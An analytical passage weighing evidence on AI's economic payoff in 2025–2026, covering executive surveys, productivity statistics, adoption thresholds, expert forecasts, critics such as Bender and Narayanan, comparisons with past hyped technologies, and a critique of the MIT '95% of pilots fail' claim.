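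Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 financial executives in late 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. They calculated that AI had raised revenue per employee by about 0.6% in 2025, based on the changes in revenue and staff that the executives attributed to it. The executives' direct estimates of the productivity gain averaged 1.8%, according to the study's *AI Survey Appendix*. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue may lag behind productivity and may not reflect improvements in quality. Executives may also overestimate the benefit, as programmers have done.

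A gain of 0.6% can still be worthwhile for a company that spends very little. The median company in the survey had revenue of $46 million and 118 employees, so a 0.6% gain would be about $2,300 in revenue per employee. The median small firm planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, mostly on subscriptions and other services. Only part of the extra revenue is profit, but the purchase could easily pay for itself.

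The companies building data centres need much more. If their equipment lasts five years and investors want a return of 10% a year, the $1 trillion spent in 2026 must earn about $264 billion a year after running costs. The median company in the survey planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, so the entire AI budgets of 7 million such companies would not be enough. The money has to come from very large customers, from consumers or from spending that hasn't started yet. Expectations of profit are therefore still well ahead of results.

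Studies of the largest companies may be too early to detect an effect. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no significant link between deep use of AI and revenue per employee. But only 5.7% of these companies, fewer than 30, used AI deeply in 2025, and two-thirds of the deep adoption was in the technology sector. A study with so few adopters could miss a fairly large effect.

American productivity statistics look better. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports a calculation by Eric Basmajian of EPB Research for the three industries that use AI most, which are information, finance and professional services. Their combined output per worker has grown by about 5% a year since the end of 2022, compared with 2.2% from 2005 to 2022. In the rest of the private economy, growth rose only from 0.9% to 1.4%.

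Some of this has little to do with AI. In the information industry, output rose 35% between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2026 while employment fell 10%, so output per job rose 50%. The smaller workforce accounts for about a quarter of that increase, and technology companies might have cut staff even without AI because they had hired heavily during the pandemic. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times also found that the productivity rise began in 2022, well before today's AI agents, and barely appears in Britain, Canada or continental Europe.

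The comparison with Britain weakens the case that AI produced most of the American productivity gain. According to ITPro, the survey by Yotzov and colleagues found that 78% of American firms and 71% of British ones used AI. If using AI were enough to raise productivity this much, Britain should show some of the effect. American firms might use AI more intensively, but that would need separate evidence.

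### Why ability runs ahead of profit

An AI system can improve a great deal before it is worth using. Suppose a client can hire a freelancer for $200, or first spend $10 on an AI agent's attempt and $40 on having somebody check it. If the attempt fails, the client still has to hire the freelancer. The attempt and the check together cost $50, a quarter of the freelancer's fee, so trying the AI first saves money on average only if it succeeds more than 25% of the time.

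| Chance that the AI succeeds | Average cost of trying it first |
|---|---|
| 2.5%, the best agent in October 2025 | $245 |
| 21.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 in November 2026 | $207 |
| 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 | $167 |

In this example, an eightfold improvement would have had no economic effect, and the next doubling would have cut the client's costs by 16%. The prices are invented, but any client who has to pay for checking will face a similar threshold. Slow adoption so far is therefore weak evidence that adoption will stay slow.

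Speeding up one stage of a job also achieves little if the other stages stay the same. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of changes programmers made by 40%. Agents that programmers direct step by step brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Yet software releases rose by only 20%, according to Quartz (2026). Across four app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not increase.

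Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, so extra AI makes up poorly for a shortage of human work. To illustrate, let *c* be the amount of code written and *h* the amount of human work on reviewing, testing and deciding what to build, with both starting at 1. If they matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives an output of (½*c*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³) to the power of −⅓, which also starts at 1.

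Raising *c* by 180%, to 2.8, raises output by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by just 26%. But if AI also made the human work 50% more productive, raising *h* to 1.5, output would rise by 80%. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer similarly advises companies to look for where people spend too much of their time.

Some benefits also never appear as profit, because competition passes them on to customers as lower prices.

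Finally, the economic figures describe older systems. McKinsey finished its survey in June 2026, five months before Anthropic published Fable 5.2's score. The executives Baslandze and colleagues surveyed were describing 2025, when the best agent could do 2.5% of the freelance projects. Profits from 2025 therefore don't show that the ability AI had in November 2026 is worthless.

### What people expect next

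Anthropic published surveys of its own staff and the American public in *The AI expectations gap* (2026). In August 2026, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

A panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 looks much more cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when the panel expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records.

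These answers are closer than they look, because a discovery needs only one success, while the panel's milestone requires AI to qualify in every occupation. If there were 300 such occupations and AI had an independent 99% chance of qualifying in each by some date, it would have only about a 5% chance of qualifying in all of them. The chances are not independent in practice, but someone could consistently expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and not expect AI to qualify in the last occupation until the 2040s.

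Anthropic's staff have seen unreleased systems, which is a reason to take their answers seriously. They also chose to work at an AI company, and they may profit if others share their expectations. Their answers don't fit well with MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which people close to the work have more doubts than its distant supporters. Asking staff at several companies to bet on dated predictions would help separate knowledge from enthusiasm.

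Businesses have made shorter-term forecasts that can already be checked. They slightly underestimated how many would use AI by late 2026, but overestimated job losses. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. Only about half that share reported a reduction in 2026. In November, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman Sachs still expected the layoffs to come.

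### Oversold, slow or close at hand

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that AI is oversold. They regard "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term for many kinds of automation. They argue that language models produce plausible text without understanding it, and that readers supply the meaning. They also think the hype helps companies replace workers with poor substitutes and gain power.

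The results of 2026 count heavily against the idea that readers mostly imagine AI's abilities. Fluent prose doesn't help a proof pass a program that checks it, and the evaluators of the freelance projects compared the AI's work with a professional's. Bender and Hanna could reply that a system may do all this without understanding anything, and these tests don't settle that. But somebody deciding whether to use AI for a project mainly needs to know whether the work will be good enough.

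Their argument about employers is stronger. Lichtenberg reports that American companies cited AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable between those months, so companies' stated reasons are a poor measure of what it can do. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment. Some companies may find it more flattering to blame AI for a cut than to admit that they hired too many people.

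In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may be as important as electricity, but expect its effects to spread over decades. Inventing a method, turning it into useful products and reorganising work around those products are separate steps, and the last is slow. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until owners redesigned the buildings and the work, which took about forty years.

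So far, the figures on use and profit fit this account well. Most users apply AI to only a few tasks, and slower human work has limited the gains from faster coding. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the freelance projects doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, because their argument is about how quickly people put AI's abilities to use.

It is uncertain whether AI will need as long as electricity did. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants to benefit from electricity, but companies can use AI agents over an existing internet connection, and the agents can do some of the reorganising themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had already decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. If large productivity gains spread beyond the technology industry, and beyond the United States, within the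 next few years, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has by contrast recently shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

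The Riemann proof, which came a week later, makes his change of mind look more reasonable, at least for fields where a computer can check the answer. AI research is partly like this, since researchers can measure whether a new training method produces a better model, but experiments take time and computing power. "Every field" also includes many where good feedback takes years, such as the treatment of chronic illness, where a doctor can't quickly try many treatments on one patient.

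Other people who follow the field closely still expect a longer wait. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Patel's forecast is much easier to test than most promises about superintelligence, because part of it is supposed to happen by about the end of 2028. If he is right, AI systems should soon be choosing and running research projects as well as the best human teams. Their scores should also keep rising on work that no computer can check. If AI improves quickly in mathematics and programming but stalls in other fields, he will have generalised too far.

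### How AI compares with the earlier cases

Like nanotechnology, AI is a broad name for very different things. Programs that prove theorems about prime numbers, answer customers or forecast storms are all called "AI", so success in one area can raise expectations of the others. Governments justify spending on AI by pointing to rivals, as they did with the Fifth Generation project. As with fuel cells, suppliers are spending heavily before most customers have shown that they will pay.

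AI has far more users than Horizon Worlds or fuel cell cars. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September 2026. Horizon Worlds never had more than a couple of hundred thousand a month, and people worldwide bought only about 13,000 fuel cell cars in 2024. Many of OpenAI's users pay nothing, but people who return every week presumably find something useful. They can also judge OpenAI's products by trying them, which the public can't do with pig-organ transplants.

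AI also brings in far more revenue than nanotechnology did. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to Xinhua. The whole market for nanomaterials, tools and devices was less than $12 billion in 2009, nearly a decade after Clinton's speech. Nvidia's sales are mostly costs to other AI companies, not money they have earned. Still, early AI research depended so heavily on a few public agencies that a single report could do great damage. Another AI winter would now require many companies and investors to lose confidence, and the fall in share prices in autumn 2026 has not yet stopped them from building.

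Perhaps the most important difference is how quickly people can check claims about ability. Mathematicians confirmed the Riemann proof in a day. Xenotransplantation researchers waited decades to learn whether a pig's heart could keep a patient alive, and a 1967 forecast about the year 2000 took a generation to judge. If a company exaggerates what its newest model can do, thousands of users may contradict it that week.

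Nobody can confirm in a day that a data centre will earn back its cost or that AI will transform medicine, so people can go on believing promises about profit and social change much longer than promises about test scores. Test results also go out of date quickly. Mazeika and colleagues were right in October 2025 that most remote work was far beyond AI agents, but anyone still citing their 2.5% figure in December 2026 is badly underestimating the agents.

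### The claim that 95% of projects fail

Weak evidence can draw as much attention when it makes a technology look bad. *The GenAI Divide* (July 2025), by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at Project NANDA, a group at MIT, reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. In August, Fortune turned this into a headline saying that 95% of companies' pilot projects were failing. Technology shares fell the next day, and several news outlets partly blamed the report.

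Challapally and colleagues reviewed more than 300 publicly described AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 business leaders at conferences. They then estimated, for two kinds of tool, how many organisations reached each stage.

| Share of all organisations that | General-purpose chatbots | Tools for specific tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
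| Put them into use successfully | 40% | 5% |

The famous 95% counts every organisation that did not succeed with a task-specific tool, including the 80% that never ran a pilot of one, so it is not the failure rate for pilots. By the same estimates, a quarter of the organisations that piloted a task-specific tool succeeded, which gives a failure rate of 75%. For general-purpose chatbots, four-fifths of the organisations that ran a pilot went on to use them, which gives a failure rate of 20%.

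The 5% is also very uncertain. A tool counted as successful if users or executives said it had markedly improved productivity or profit, so the estimate depended on people's impressions rather than financial accounts. Challapally and colleagues called their figures only "directionally accurate". If the 5% came from the 52 organisations they interviewed, it represents two or three of them. Even if those organisations had been a random sample, which they were not, three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

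Project NANDA also had an interest in the result, because a finding that today's products fail can help promote the next kind. It develops infrastructure for AI agents that can work together, and the report recommended tools that remember and learn, which such agents are meant to do.

Many readers probably accepted the 95% figure because it had MIT's name on it and confirmed what they already suspected. Later articles treated it as established. ITPro, for example, wrote that the survey in which nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity "fits with" MIT's finding that 95% of pilots had failed. The two figures measure different things, since a company can have a successful pilot in one department without any visible effect on its overall productivity. About three in ten firms in the survey didn't use AI at all.

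Better surveys support a weaker claim, that most companies had made little profit from AI by the middle of 2026. But 37% of McKinsey's respondents reported at least some profit from it, which is hard to reconcile with 95% of organisations getting nothing. McKinsey sells advice on using AI, so its respondents may be unusually keen on it.
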